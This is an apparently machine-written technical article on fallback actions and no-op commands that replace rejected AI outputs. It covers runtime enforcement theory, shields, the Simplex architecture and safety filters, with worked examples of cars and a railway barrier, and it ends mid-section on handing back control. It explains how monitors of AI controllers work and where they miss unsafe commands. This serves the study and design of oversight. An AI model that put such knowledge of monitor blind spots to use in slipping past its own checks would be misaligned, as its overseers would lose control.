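# Fallback actions and no-operation commands in place of rejected AI outputs

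## What replacing an unsafe command means

A fallback action is a command that a safety mechanism sends in place of one it has classified as unsafe. Engineers use fallback actions where a computer controls something that can do damage, such as a train, an aircraft, a car, a factory robot or, more recently, a language-model agent with access to somebody's files. A runtime monitor checks commands while the system operates. Some monitors only block unsafe commands. Others send a substitute, which may be a stop, a manoeuvre, the output of a simpler controller, or a no-operation command ("no-op" for short), which is meant to change nothing.

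Whether refusing a command is cautious depends on what the machine does without a new instruction, and this varies greatly between machines.

### The control loop and four responses

The monitor is part of a loop, which Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) describe for robots in *Physical AI*. Sensors measure the robot's body and surroundings, a model selects an action, a controller turns the action into commands, and actuators such as motors and brakes apply them. The sensors then measure the result, and the cycle repeats. The body and surroundings keep changing during the computation, so a command can be out of date before it takes effect. A software agent uses tools, such as a file system or a payment service, in place of actuators.

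*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) puts a check between the model and the hardware. The paper is a review of research on such checks, written by Barak Or, who heads the company STATE16. The check takes in the proposed action, an estimate of the current state, the constraints in force and any evidence of how reliable the estimate is. It can then authorize the action, modify it, block it, fall back to something else, or escalate to a human.

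A monitor can respond to an unsafe command in four ways that differ in what happens to the machine. Suppose a warehouse robot's planning model commands 1.2 metres per second down an aisle, and the monitor detects too little clear space ahead. The monitor can shut the system down, so the planner sends nothing more until a person restarts it. It can reject only this command, which then never reaches the motors, and the planner may send a different one a fraction of a second later. It can send a no-operation command (no-op). Or it can send some other action, such as hard braking, a slow reverse, or a modified command of 0.4 metres per second. Escalating to a person is not a fifth response, because the robot must still do something while the person reads the alert.

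Rejection and no-op are easy to confuse, since both aim to leave things alone. The difference is in who makes the choice. With a no-op, the designer of the monitor has picked a particular instruction. With a rejection, the outcome depends on whatever the motor controller does when no instruction arrives, and an engineer who had never heard of the monitor may have configured that years earlier. (The distinction also matters to the formal theory of what different classes of monitor can enforce.)

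### Four meanings of "no-op"

A no-op is well defined on a computer processor, which does nothing and moves on to the next instruction. A motor has no equivalent, because its current always has a value, even if that value is zero, and somebody has to choose it. In practice, "no-op" can mean at least four things: sending no command, sending a command of zero, repeating the last command, or holding the present position.

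These options affect the warehouse robot differently. If its commands are velocities, a zero command makes the motors brake, while repeating the last command keeps the robot rolling at the same speed. If its commands are torques, a zero command lets it coast. To hold the robot still on a ramp, the motors must work continuously against gravity, even though the robot appears to be doing nothing. Sending no command can have any of these results, depending on the receiving device's settings.

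Makers of industrial controllers leave those settings to the customer. In Rockwell Automation's *Configure output states on a analog output module*, the engineer chooses whether an output holds its last value after a fault or goes to a value the engineer has entered. The module in Siemens' *Digital output module DQ 8x24VDC/2A 8xM12* (2021) can be set to switch the output off, keep the last value or output a configured substitute when the central controller stops. According to Schneider Electric's *Controller States and Output Behavior*, typical controllers offer a choice between a default value and the current one. These settings cover stopped or faulty controllers rather than refused commands, but a monitor that blocks a command by cutting the connection may well trigger them.

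Is one convention simply better? Control engineers have studied a close cousin of the problem, in which a wireless link between controller and actuator loses some of the commands. Schenato (2009), in *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?*, compared sending zero with repeating the last input. The simplest version of the model has a single number x, the distance from where the system ought to be, which changes at each step according to

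x(k+1) = a·x(k) + u(k)

where u is the input that the actuator applies. If a is larger than 1, the error grows whenever nobody corrects it. The link loses each command with probability ν, independently of the others. On a loss, the zero strategy sets u(k) = 0 and the hold strategy sets u(k) = u(k−1).

Suppose first that only the squared error counts, not control effort. Starting from an error of 1, and with the controller tuned as well as possible for each strategy, the expected total squared error is 1/(1 − νa²) for zero and (1 − ν²a²)/(1 − νa²)² for hold. If a = 1.2, so that the error grows by a fifth per step, and ν = 0.5, so that half of the commands are lost, the total is about 3.6 for zero and 8.2 for hold. Hold does worse because it overshoots when the actuator repeats a correction that already cancelled the error. Both strategies fail altogether at the same loss rate, 1/a², or about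 69% here.

When the objective penalizes control effort heavily enough, the best commands are small and vary slowly, so the previous command is a good guess at the next. Holding it then performs better than applying zero as long as losses are rare, but zero performs better again near the critical loss rate. Schenato concluded that neither strategy is superior in general, even for a system with one variable.

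That conclusion has not ended the disagreement. *Optimal Control for Discrete-time NCSs with Input Delay and Markovian Packet Losses* (2020) says that holding is better in most cases, especially while the system is still settling. Schenato started from much the same intuition, but the calculation does not support it as a general rule. Both conventions remain in use. *Stabilization of infinite-dimensional systems under quantization and packet loss* (2024) simulates both, for lost measurements rather than lost commands, and the system settles under either.

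There are two reasons to be careful in applying these results to monitors. Losses in Schenato's model are random and independent of one another, whereas a monitor refuses commands when the situation is already dangerous, so it probably refuses several in a row, which is when holding does badly. Holding also repeats the output of the controller that the monitor has just found at fault. If the AI had been drifting towards a bad decision for several steps, its last accepted command may be only slightly better than the rejected one.

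### One car on a bend

A car illustrates the ambiguity. It is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) round a left-hand bend with a radius of 100 metres when the monitor rejects a steering command. No other steering command arrives for the next two seconds. The car's speed stays constant, which also means choosing a throttle command.

With zero steering, the wheels point straight ahead and the car leaves the bend along a tangent. After travelling a distance s, it is about s²/(2R) from its intended path, where R is the radius of the bend. The gap is 1.1 metres after one second and 4.5 metres after two. A car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so it crosses the lane marking in about 0.9 seconds.

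If the fallback repeats the last steering angle, the car keeps turning at the same rate, which is correct for as long as the bend continues. If the road straightens at the moment of the rejection, the car goes off towards the inside of the bend, by the same distances.

If no message arrives, the car's path depends on its steering hardware. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an electronic steering system in which a faulty motor goes torque-free, meaning it stops pushing in either direction. If the car's only steering motor does this when messages stop, forces on the tyres turn the wheels back towards the centre. If the wheels take one second to return at a steady rate, the car follows a widening curve between the other two paths.

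| What the steering receives | Bend continues: error after 1 s / 2 s | Road straightens: error after 1 s / 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Zero steering | 1.1 m / 4.5 m to the outside | none |
| Last steering angle | none | 1.1 m / 4.5 m to the inside |
| No message, motor torque-free | 0.4 m / 2.6 m to the outside | 0.8 m / 1.9 m to the inside |

No row keeps the car in its lane in both cases. The best row depends on the shape of the road ahead, and a steering motor has no information about that, so any fixed default works only if the road happens to suit it.

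The same difficulty arises in reinforcement learning, where an AI system learns by collecting rewards. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, examine penalties for changing the world more than a task requires. Such a penalty measures change against a baseline, usually a policy that always takes an action that does nothing, on the assumption that such an action exists. Doing nothing is often safe for a cleaning robot, but they point out that it would probably cause a crash if the system were driving on a highway. Measuring from the start of the episode does not help either if the system took over from a human driver when the car was already moving. They call the design of safe baselines for continuous control an open problem. The fix they consider is a policy that experts know to be safe, but such a policy takes time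 to build and is not always feasible.

### Safe states

A rejection is harmless only if the system is safe without a new command. Engineers use the term "safe state" for a condition in which the system can remain without causing harm. Stolte and colleagues define it as a "state in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk", which allows some risk. The US rules for automatic train control, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), are stricter and require a state that cannot cause death, injury, or damage to property or the environment when the system fails.

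The terms fail-safe and fail-operational describe how a design relates to its safe state. A railway signal is fail-safe if it shows its most restrictive indication when its circuit is interrupted. This is safe because a train can wait at a red signal. EASA's *Annex I Definitions for terms used in Annexes II to VIII* defines an automatic landing system as fail-operational if it can still complete the approach and landing after a failure close to the ground. This matters because an aircraft in the air cannot stop and wait.

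Stolte and colleagues found that automotive publications use "fail-operational" in conflicting senses. Some mean that the system keeps working as normal, and others that it keeps working just long enough to reach a safe state. Their taxonomy reserves the term for full performance and calls reduced performance "fail-degraded". The looser sense is enough here, so "fail-operational" describes a system that keeps working after a fault because stopping is not safe.

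Safety is also a property of the whole system, not of the component that stops acting. The steering example from Stolte and colleagues has two motors. When one stops producing torque, the effect on the car depends on how much force the other can supply. If the other motor can supply all the force the car needs, the car steers as before. If it is weaker, the car may still be safe to drive, but with less steering force.

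An AI system can issue an unsafe command without any fault, while all the hardware works as designed. Stolte and colleagues limit their fail-safe and fail-operational categories to faults in systems with an adequate specification, though they intend their definition of a safe state to cover inadequate specifications too. A car that meets every fail-safe requirement for broken parts may therefore still have no good way to respond to an unsafe command issued when all its parts are working.

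A safe state may also lie some distance away. A stationary warehouse robot is usually safe, but a moving one has to get there first. Or calculates the distance needed as

d = vτ + v²/(2b) + m

where v is the speed, τ the delay before the brakes act, b the braking deceleration and m a safety margin. At 1.2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking at 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, the result is 0.95 metres. Now let a badly placed pallet cut the clearance that the robot can rely on to 0.8 metres. The monitor should refuse to let the robot continue. If the robot is already moving at that speed, an immediate zero-velocity command stops it after 0.75 metres, with 5 centimetres left and most of the margin gone. Repeating the last velocity uses up the whole clearance in two thirds of a second. Timing therefore matters as much as the choice of action, since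 a state is recoverable only while some available sequence of commands still avoids harm.

### False alarms, missed detections and availability

A monitor raises a false alarm when it intervenes against a command that would have been safe, and makes a missed detection when it lets an unsafe command through. In the warehouse, an out-of-date map that omits the pallet could cause a missed detection, because the aisle would appear clear and the monitor would let the robot drive on. Or's term "silent failure" covers this case as well as commands that the monitor authorized on insufficient evidence but that happened to turn out well.

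Monitors that allow fewer unsafe commands tend to reject more safe ones, and vice versa. The conservative monitor that Or describes authorizes an action only if it is safe in every state consistent with the sensor readings. When the readings get worse, the set of possible states grows, and the monitor starts to reject safe commands.

Those refusals first reduce availability, the share of time or tasks in which the system delivers its service. A robot that never moves, for example, has no missed detections but also has zero availability. For aircraft navigation, EASA defines availability as the portion of the time in use during which the crew or autopilot receives reliable information.

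A false alarm can do more harm than interrupting service. The railway rules in the eCFR use the term "false restrictive" for a semaphore arm that is more restrictive than it should be. The train stops unnecessarily and its passengers arrive late. In the car on the bend, with zero steering as the no-op, a false alarm creates a hazard because the monitor replaces a good command from the AI with one that takes the car out of its lane within a second. A monitor's error rates are therefore of little use for judging safety unless we also know when doing nothing, or doing the default, is safe.

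## What halting, suppressing and substituting monitors can enforce

Whether doing nothing is safe depends partly on the rule the monitor has to enforce. For example, an unreliable computer might control the barrier at a level crossing by sending "raise", "lower" or "hold" at each tick of a clock, where "hold" keeps the barrier where it is. A monitor between the computer and the barrier's motor has to enforce two rules. The first is a prohibition on raising the barrier while a train is in the section of track around the crossing. The second is an obligation to have the barrier down within two ticks of detecting a train. Whether the monitor can guarantee both rules depends on what it can do to a command, a question computer scientists study under the name of runtime enforcement.

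### Monitors that can only halt

The simplest monitor can only terminate the program it watches. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, modelled it as a security automaton, a state machine that runs alongside the program. One of his examples is the rule that a program must not send messages after reading a file. The automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and moves from the first to the second when the program reads a file. The second state has no transition for sending, so if the program tries to send a message, the monitor terminates the program before the message leaves.

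Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. In this technical sense, a rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the rule. The rule about files is a safety property, but "Every customer who pays eventually gets the service" is not, because at any moment the service might still come. A monitor that ended the run would not get the customer the service either.

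The barrier's prohibition is a safety property, and a halting monitor can enforce it as long as the barrier stays put when its controller stops. The obligation is also a safety property, since the violation is final once two ticks have passed with the barrier up, but halting cannot enforce it. Schneider noticed the same problem with a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a set number of seconds, because a monitor can stop the program but not the clock. If the limit counts the program's execution steps instead, a monitor can enforce it, because a stopped program takes no more steps. At a level crossing, a controller stopped with the barrier up would comply with such a limit, but the train would still be coming.

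*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) built this exception into the theory. It separates actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as a clock tick. A halting monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure", because only a login can break that rule and the monitor can block logins. It cannot enforce "deliver within three time units of a request", because the fourth tick without a delivery breaks that rule and the monitor cannot block ticks. The barrier's two rules differ in the same way, since a "raise" command breaks the prohibition and a tick breaks the obligation.

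### Suppressing and inserting commands

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) gave the monitor more powers. A suppression automaton can drop a single action and let the program continue. An insertion automaton can add actions that the program never requested. An edit automaton can do both, so it can also replace one action with another.

They judge a monitor by two criteria. Soundness means that everything the monitor outputs obeys the rule. Transparency means that the monitor preserves the meaning of any run that already obeyed the rule. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a monitor that never outputs anything is sound for every rule they consider.

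The ability to suppress or insert actions does not let a monitor enforce more rules than halting does in one important setting, where the program may do anything and the monitor must pass on each action of a legal run before it looks at the next. Ligatti and colleagues proved that halting, suppressing, inserting and editing monitors then all enforce exactly the safety properties. Suppose, for example, that a market requires customers to pay for the apples they take, before or afterwards. When a customer has taken some apples but not yet paid, the monitor has to intervene, because the run might end there. If the customer then pays, the monitor has tampered with a legal run, which violates transparency.

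A monitor that can edit the run can enforce more than one that can only halt it, provided the monitor is allowed to delay actions. It can hold back "take" until "pay" arrives and then release both, or discard "take" if no payment follows. By holding actions back and re-inserting them later, an edit automaton can enforce any property of finite runs in this framework. A monitor that can only suppress actions cannot enforce even the market policy, because dropping "take" would spoil an honest purchase and letting it through would risk a theft.

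Insertion can also help without a delay if the monitor has some information about what the program can do. *More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002) considers programs that must release a resource, such as a locked file, by a fixed point. If engineers have adapted the programs to signal when they are about to stop, the monitor can insert the missing release when that point arrives. This is like inserting "lower" just before the barrier's deadline.

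Suppression is often enough to enforce prohibitions. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2018) gives a procedure that turns any formula in the safety part of a widely used logic into a monitor that only suppresses. In one example, a server must not accept two requests in a row without answering the first. The monitor drops the repeated requests but cannot make the server answer.

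### Actions outside the monitor's control

All of this assumes that the monitor can block or insert any action it needs to. In *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, Khoury and Hallé (2018) drop this assumption and sort actions by whether the monitor can both block and insert them, only block them, only insert them, or only observe them. They use an example from Ligatti and colleagues in which a program sends an email and acts on the reply. A monitor can block the email, but it cannot wait for a genuine reply before deciding whether to send it, because no reply will come until the email is sent.

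Edit automata are considerably less powerful than they appear, because a monitor can hold back a stretch of a run only if it can block every action in it and insert each one again later. Khoury and Hallé conclude that a monitor that must reproduce every legal run exactly can enforce a time limit on holding a resource only if it can block and reinsert every action between acquisition and release. A monitor that can only observe actions can enforce only the rule that permits everything.

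A fallback action has to be one that the monitor can produce by itself. Bauer and colleagues give the example of two parties who must exchange signed documents. If only one party signs, the monitor cannot insert the other party's signature without that party's private key. The barrier's monitor can block "raise" and insert "lower", but it cannot control the clock or the train.

### Systems that need an output at every tick

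The barrier cannot wait either, because it is a reactive system, which reads inputs and emits outputs at every tick for as long as it operates. *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, 2016) presents a monitor for such systems. The enforcer must be sound and transparent, emit exactly one event for each event it receives, never take back an event it has emitted, and handle each tick's inputs before its outputs. It therefore cannot simply reject a bad command and must emit something in its place.

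Applied to the barrier, each tick goes as follows.

1. The enforcer reads the sensor, which reports a train.
2. It checks whether the rule allows any output at all with this input. If not, it replaces the input with an acceptable one.
3. It runs the controller on that input and reads the controller's output, say "raise".
4. It checks the input and output together. An acceptable output goes through unchanged. Otherwise the enforcer picks an acceptable one, which under the prohibition means "hold" or "lower".
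5. It releases the result, updates its record of the current state and waits for the next tick.

The second step makes sense in Pinisetty and colleagues' case study of a pacemaker, where the enforcer corrects flawed signals in which two chambers of the heart seem to beat at once. It is more doubtful for a railway barrier, where the enforcer might satisfy its rule by sending the controller a reading that shows no train when there is one. A rule for the barrier should therefore leave an acceptable output for every sensor reading, which is stricter than what Pinisetty and colleagues require.

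One condition for enforcing a safety property is that, from every non-violating state, at least one combination of input and output leads to another non-violating state. Some properties fail this condition because they contain dead ends, which are non-violating states where every possible next event is a violation. Transparency requires the enforcer to pass an event that doesn't yet violate the property, even if it leads to a dead end. The remedy is to treat each dead end as a violation, look for new dead ends that this creates, and repeat. If this process eliminates the starting state, no enforcer for the property exists.

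The checks take little computing time. On a 1 GHz embedded processor, enforcement lengthened the average tick by 12 to 39% across the test programs. For the largest program, the pacemaker with a simulated heart, the average tick rose from 9.2 to 10.3 microseconds.

### Shields

When several replacements are acceptable, the basic algorithm of Pinisetty and colleagues picks one at random. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) restricts the choice. Its shield is a monitor that an algorithm generates from a short list of rules, without examining the controller. One example uses the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The two lights must never be green together, both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. A shield that always showed red on both roads would obey all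 three rules but stop all traffic. Bloem and colleagues therefore require minimum interference as well as correctness, meaning that the shield may change an output only if necessary, and as little as possible.

The algorithm treats the problem as a game in which, at each tick, the environment picks an input and the shield then picks an output. The shield wins if the rules hold forever. The winning region is the set of states from which the shield can win whatever the inputs. These states correspond to a machine's recoverable states. The shield chooses outputs that keep the game inside this region, so it avoids dead ends for every sensor reading without editing the readings.

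When a shield corrects an output, more than one correction may be valid. Suppose the farm road has a green light and the controller turns both lights green. The shield can keep only the farm road green or turn both lights red. A correct controller might have done either, so the shield keeps track of both possibilities until later outputs rule one out. Bloem and colleagues also let the shield depart from the controller's outputs for at most k consecutive ticks after a violation. If a second violation occurs during that recovery, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, where it still enforces the rules but without having to stay close to the controller's outputs.

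According to *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (2019), Wu and colleagues criticised this design for handling bursts of errors badly and proposed a shield that minimises the deviation at each step instead. The criticism probably matters more for AI controllers than for the hardware designs Bloem and colleagues had in mind, because a model that misreads a scene at one step is likely to misread it at the next.

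### Acting between ticks

A moving machine can also break a rule between two ticks, when no command is due. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) extends the enforcer to hybrid systems, which combine discrete commands with continuous motion. This enforcer uses equations of motion to predict what will happen before the next tick, and it can insert a command at any moment. Its explicit no-op, the "stutter", continues the previous command.

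Their example is a cruise control that must stay more than 10 metres behind a car travelling at 50 km/h. Nine seconds into the run, the gap is 79 metres and the faulty controller commands acceleration. The enforcer sends a stutter instead, so the car keeps cruising at 19.4 metres per second and closes the gap by about 5.5 metres every second. At that rate, it would break the rule between 12 and 13 seconds later. But at 10.67 seconds, with the gap at 70 metres, the enforcer inserts "decelerate" without waiting for the next tick. The gap is still above 55 metres when the run ends at 15 seconds. The average response time was 4.67 milliseconds, compared with a tick of one second.

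Here the no-op gives the enforcer time, but the car stays safe because the enforcer can also send "decelerate", at a threshold that leaves enough room for it to work. Sarwar and colleagues' formal condition does not quite capture this, since it counts a rule as enforceable if in every acceptable state some command leads to another acceptable state. Taken literally, every rule meets that condition, because the no-op is always available and changes nothing at the instant the enforcer sends it. The method is also limited to models simple enough for the enforcer to compute their future motion, and Sarwar and colleagues leave obligations in general to future work.

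### The barrier with a deadline

Now suppose the barrier takes two ticks to come down, and each "lower" moves it one step, with a halfway position in between. A train is in the section and the controller commands "raise". If the prohibition is the only rule, "hold" is a valid replacement in every position, and the monitor can repeat it for as long as the train is there. If the deadline also applies, the valid commands depend on the barrier's position and the time left.

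| Barrier | Ticks left | Valid under the prohibition alone | Valid under both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2 | hold, lower | lower |
| Up | 1 | hold, lower | none |
| Halfway | 2 | hold, lower | hold, lower |
| Halfway | 1 | hold, lower | lower |
| Down | any | hold, lower | hold, lower |

Suppose the barrier is up when the sensor detects the train, and the monitor replaces "raise" with "hold". This breaks no rule yet, but the barrier now needs two more steps and has one tick left, which is the dead end in the second row. A monitor that checks only whether its next command breaks a rule will still reach it. If the designer removes the dead end as Pinisetty and colleagues propose, "lower" becomes the only valid command in the first row. The third row could arise if a second train arrives while the barrier is rising after the first, and there the monitor can issue "hold" once but not twice.

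All of this assumes that the no-op holds the barrier in position. If the no-op instead continued the previous command, like the stutter in the cruise control, a barrier that was already rising would keep rising and break the prohibition too.

A no-op can therefore enforce a prohibition, as long as it does not itself do the forbidden thing, but it can fail to meet an obligation. If the barrier is up, the monitor must send "lower" at the first tick to meet the deadline, even if the controller's own command was a harmless-looking "hold".

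## When the monitor must intervene and when it can hand back control

The monitor at the level crossing can count the ticks left before its deadline, but the monitor in a moving car must use the car's speed, its brakes and the road ahead to calculate how much longer the AI can stay in control. Most methods for doing this descend from Simplex, an architecture that engineers developed in the 1990s for a rather different purpose.

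### Simplex

In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) wanted to let operators safely upgrade control software while a system was running, even if the new module contained errors. In *The Simplex architecture for safe online control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) demonstrated the idea on a process that uses plasma to deposit thin films.

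Simplex has two controllers. The advanced controller performs well but is unverified. The backup controller is simpler, and engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe. Decision logic monitors the system's state and passes on the commands of one controller or the other. Crenshaw (2008) describes the result as a system with the safety of one algorithm and the features of the other.

The unverified component in Simplex was originally a software upgrade, and now it is often a neural network. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) treats Simplex as one kind of runtime assurance, which uses a monitor and a backup to constrain an unverified component. That component can even be a human pilot. The safety argument assumes nothing about the component, so it gets no harder as the component grows more complex, and engineers can replace the component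 without redoing the argument. This is a large part of the appeal for AI, where a new version may arrive every few months.

### Could the backup still recover?

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) splits every safety filter into a monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention rule. The fallback policy gives a fallback action for every state, so it can carry out a whole manoeuvre. The monitor checks whether the AI's command is acceptable. The intervention rule determines what reaches the actuators. In Simplex the rule is a switch, but it can also be a formula that adjusts the AI's command.

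A monitor that checks only whether the next command does harm can react too late, as the barrier's dead end showed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading toward a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no command can prevent the crash.

The monitor should check whether the backup could still recover after the proposed command has run for one control cycle, because a command that is harmless while it runs may still leave the system in a state the backup can't recover from. In a version of Simplex for neural controllers, Phan (2019) calls a command unrecoverable if, within one time step, it would lead to a state from which the backup controller is not guaranteed to keep the system safe.

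The guarantee follows by induction. Suppose the backup can keep the system safe from the initial state. If the AI's command passes the check, the backup can still keep the system safe one cycle later. If the command fails, the backup takes over immediately, from a state that the previous check showed to be recoverable. So the backup can always keep the system safe, whatever the AI proposes. The filter might never use the backup, because the proof only requires that it remain available.

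*Human-AI Safety* (2024) points out that this argument works for any fallback policy, as long as the monitor accurately predicts whether the policy will succeed. A clumsy fallback makes the filter intervene earlier and more often, but the system stays safe unless the monitor overestimates the fallback's chance of success.

### A car with 45 metres of clear road

A car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its backup controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The monitor checks a new command every 0.1 seconds. After a braking command, the car continues at constant speed for 0.2 seconds before the brakes act.

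If the car coasts for one more cycle, it covers 2 metres. It travels another 4 metres during the brake delay, and stopping from 20 metres per second takes 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres, so the car needs 46 metres of clear road. Accelerating during that cycle would make all three distances slightly longer, while braking at once would save the 2 metres of coasting.

| Command for the next cycle | Distance in that cycle | Brake delay | Braking | Clear road needed |
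|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 2.01 m | 4.04 m | 40.80 m | 46.9 m |
| Coast (no-op) | 2 m | 4 m | 40 m | 46 m |
| Brake at once | none | 4 m | 40 m | 44 m |

If the AI proposes accelerating with 45 metres of clear road left, a monitor that checks only the coming cycle would accept the command, because 43 metres would still be clear at the end of it. The recovery test rejects the command. It also rejects the no-op, since coasting needs 46 metres. Between 44 and 46 metres, braking still prevents a collision but the no-op does not, so a monitor that replaces unsafe commands with a no-op would still allow a collision, at a slightly lower speed.

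With 46.5 metres left, coasting passes the test. One cycle later, 44.5 metres remain and the car has to brake. Because a no-op such as coasting can be acceptable in one cycle but not the next, a monitor has to test the replacement as well as the original command.

### The margin that remains

The same calculation gives a number as well as a yes or no. Engineers call it the safety value function, written V(x) for a state x. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, define it by looking at the smallest margin to failure along a future path and asking how large the best sequence of commands can make it. For the car, the margin is the distance to the obstacle and the best sequence is to brake at once, which gives

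V = d − 0.2v − v²/10

where d is the clear road in metres and v the speed. With 45 metres left, V is 1, because the car would stop 1 metre short. After one cycle of coasting V would be −1, and after one cycle of accelerating about −1.9. The filter lets a command through if V will still be zero or more afterwards. States with V of zero or more are exactly the recoverable ones, so no filter can permit more than this without risking a crash.

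Real systems differ from their models, and Hsu and colleagues therefore include a disturbance d' that takes its worst possible value at each step:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d' of V(f(x, u, d')) }

Here g(x) is the current margin, u is the command and f gives the next state. The formula takes the smaller of the current margin and the best margin the controller can guarantee from the next step onwards under the worst disturbance. V is therefore the largest margin the controller can guarantee from now on. If the road might be wet and the brakes could deliver a deceleration of only 4 metres per second squared, braking at once needs 54 metres instead of 44.

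### What each method has to know and compute

V can be written in one line for the car, but nobody can write it down for most machines. Practical methods differ in how they deal with this.

| Method | Prepared in advance | Computed in each cycle | What reaches the actuators if the AI's command fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precomputed recoverable set | A model, a verified backup controller and the set itself | The next state, and whether it lies in the set | The backup controller's command |
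| Black-Box Simplex | A model and a small set of safe end states | A simulation of a complete backup plan | The next command of the last plan that passed |
| Predictive safety filter | A model, limits on its errors and safe end states | A search for a plan close to the AI's command | The first command of the plan found |
| Control barrier function | A model and a valid barrier function | A search for one command | The nearest command that meets the barrier condition |

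Precomputing the recoverable set leaves little to compute at runtime, but the precomputation itself can be enormous. The standard numerical method divides the state space into a grid. With 100 points per variable, a system with two variables needs 10,000 grid points and a system with six needs a trillion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, avoid the grid by searching for a function that proves a region recoverable, but that region is usually smaller than the full recoverable set.

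A stored set also describes the machine as it was when engineers computed the set. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that a physical failure can change the system's dynamics so much that the original Simplex design no longer works. For example, verifying a backup controller for a car with four working brakes gives little assurance that it will work after one brake fails.

*Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) presents Black-Box Simplex, which checks safety at runtime instead of requiring anyone to verify the backup controller in advance.

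1. The AI proposes a command, and the monitor predicts the state one cycle later.
2. From that predicted state, the backup controller proposes a complete plan. For the car this might be 42 braking commands, enough for 4.2 seconds.
3. The monitor simulates the plan. If it reaches a safe end state without harm on the way, the AI's command goes through and the monitor stores the plan.
4. If not, the monitor sends the next command from the plan it stored last.

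A bad plan from the backup controller cannot cause a crash here, because it fails the check and an older, good plan is still stored. The backup can therefore be a neural network that usually finds clever escapes but occasionally proposes bad plans. Hobbs and colleagues mention that for spacecraft, the end state can be a safe orbit instead of a standstill. The method requires an accurate simulation, and they caution that predictions become more sensitive to noise as the backup plan gets longer.

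The one-cycle test can be too cautious, however, because it judges the AI by what would happen if the backup took over almost immediately, even when the AI's own course is safe. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a general source of excess caution. For example, suppose a car is approaching a level crossing at 10 metres per second and is forbidden to stop on the rails. Each cycle moves the place where the car could stop 1 metre further on. Eventually that place is on the rails, so the monitor rejects the AI's command and the car always stops in front of the crossing, even when there are no trains on the line.

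Kim and colleagues compare this test, which they call model predictive shielding, with a method called gatekeeper, which also tries later switching times. Gatekeeper might find that two more seconds of the AI's driving followed by braking would leave the car safely on the far side. They prove that gatekeeper leaves the AI in control in every state where shielding does, and it can do so in others. But the monitor has to predict the AI's commands for those two seconds, which is easy for a fixed formula and much harder for a large neural network reacting to camera images.

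In each cycle, a predictive safety filter works out a new escape plan whose first command is as close as possible to what the AI proposed. With 46.5 metres of clear road, it would cut the AI's acceleration from 2 to about 1.2 metres per second squared, where a switching filter would brake. The gain is small in this case, since the car must brake fully one cycle later. To allow for disturbances, the filter treats obstacles as larger than they are. If the search finds no plan in time, the filter can continue with the last one it found.

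A control barrier function starts to intervene earlier and more gently. It is a function h that is zero or more in a safe set, and the filter picks the command closest to the AI's that satisfies

ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from danger, h may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may hardly fall at all.

Suppose the car's filter uses the margin V as h and allows it to shrink by at most a tenth per cycle. Coasting at 20 metres per second uses up 2 metres of margin per cycle, so the filter allows it only with a margin of at least 20 metres, or 64 metres of clear road. Accelerating at 2 metres per second squared requires 72.5 metres of clear road. The switching filter allows coasting down to 46 metres and accelerating down to 46.9. Limiting how fast the margin shrinks gives passengers a smoother ride, but the AI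 loses full control some 20 metres sooner. Hobbs and colleagues say the designer makes this choice through α.

Finding a valid h is difficult. The distance to the obstacle, for example, does not work because braking changes the speed first and the distance only later, so the condition cannot distinguish one braking command from another. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that an invalid barrier function can leave the filter with no admissible command, for instance when another car cuts in aggressively. One remedy is to build the barrier from a known backup manoeuvre, which guarantees that at least one command is always admissible, provided the model is right.

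Wang and colleagues suggest choosing between these methods mainly by the number of state variables and whether anyone can write down the equations of motion. They recommend learned approximations for large systems. Hsu and colleagues say that a filter whose monitor is a learned value function has no guarantee. A learned fallback policy is less of a problem if a simulation checks its plans at runtime, so it seems better to use the neural network for the fallback than for the monitor.

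### Handing back control

After the backup takes control, the simplest rule is to return control to the AI as soon as one of its commands passes the test. Hobbs and colleagues call this an unlatched design.

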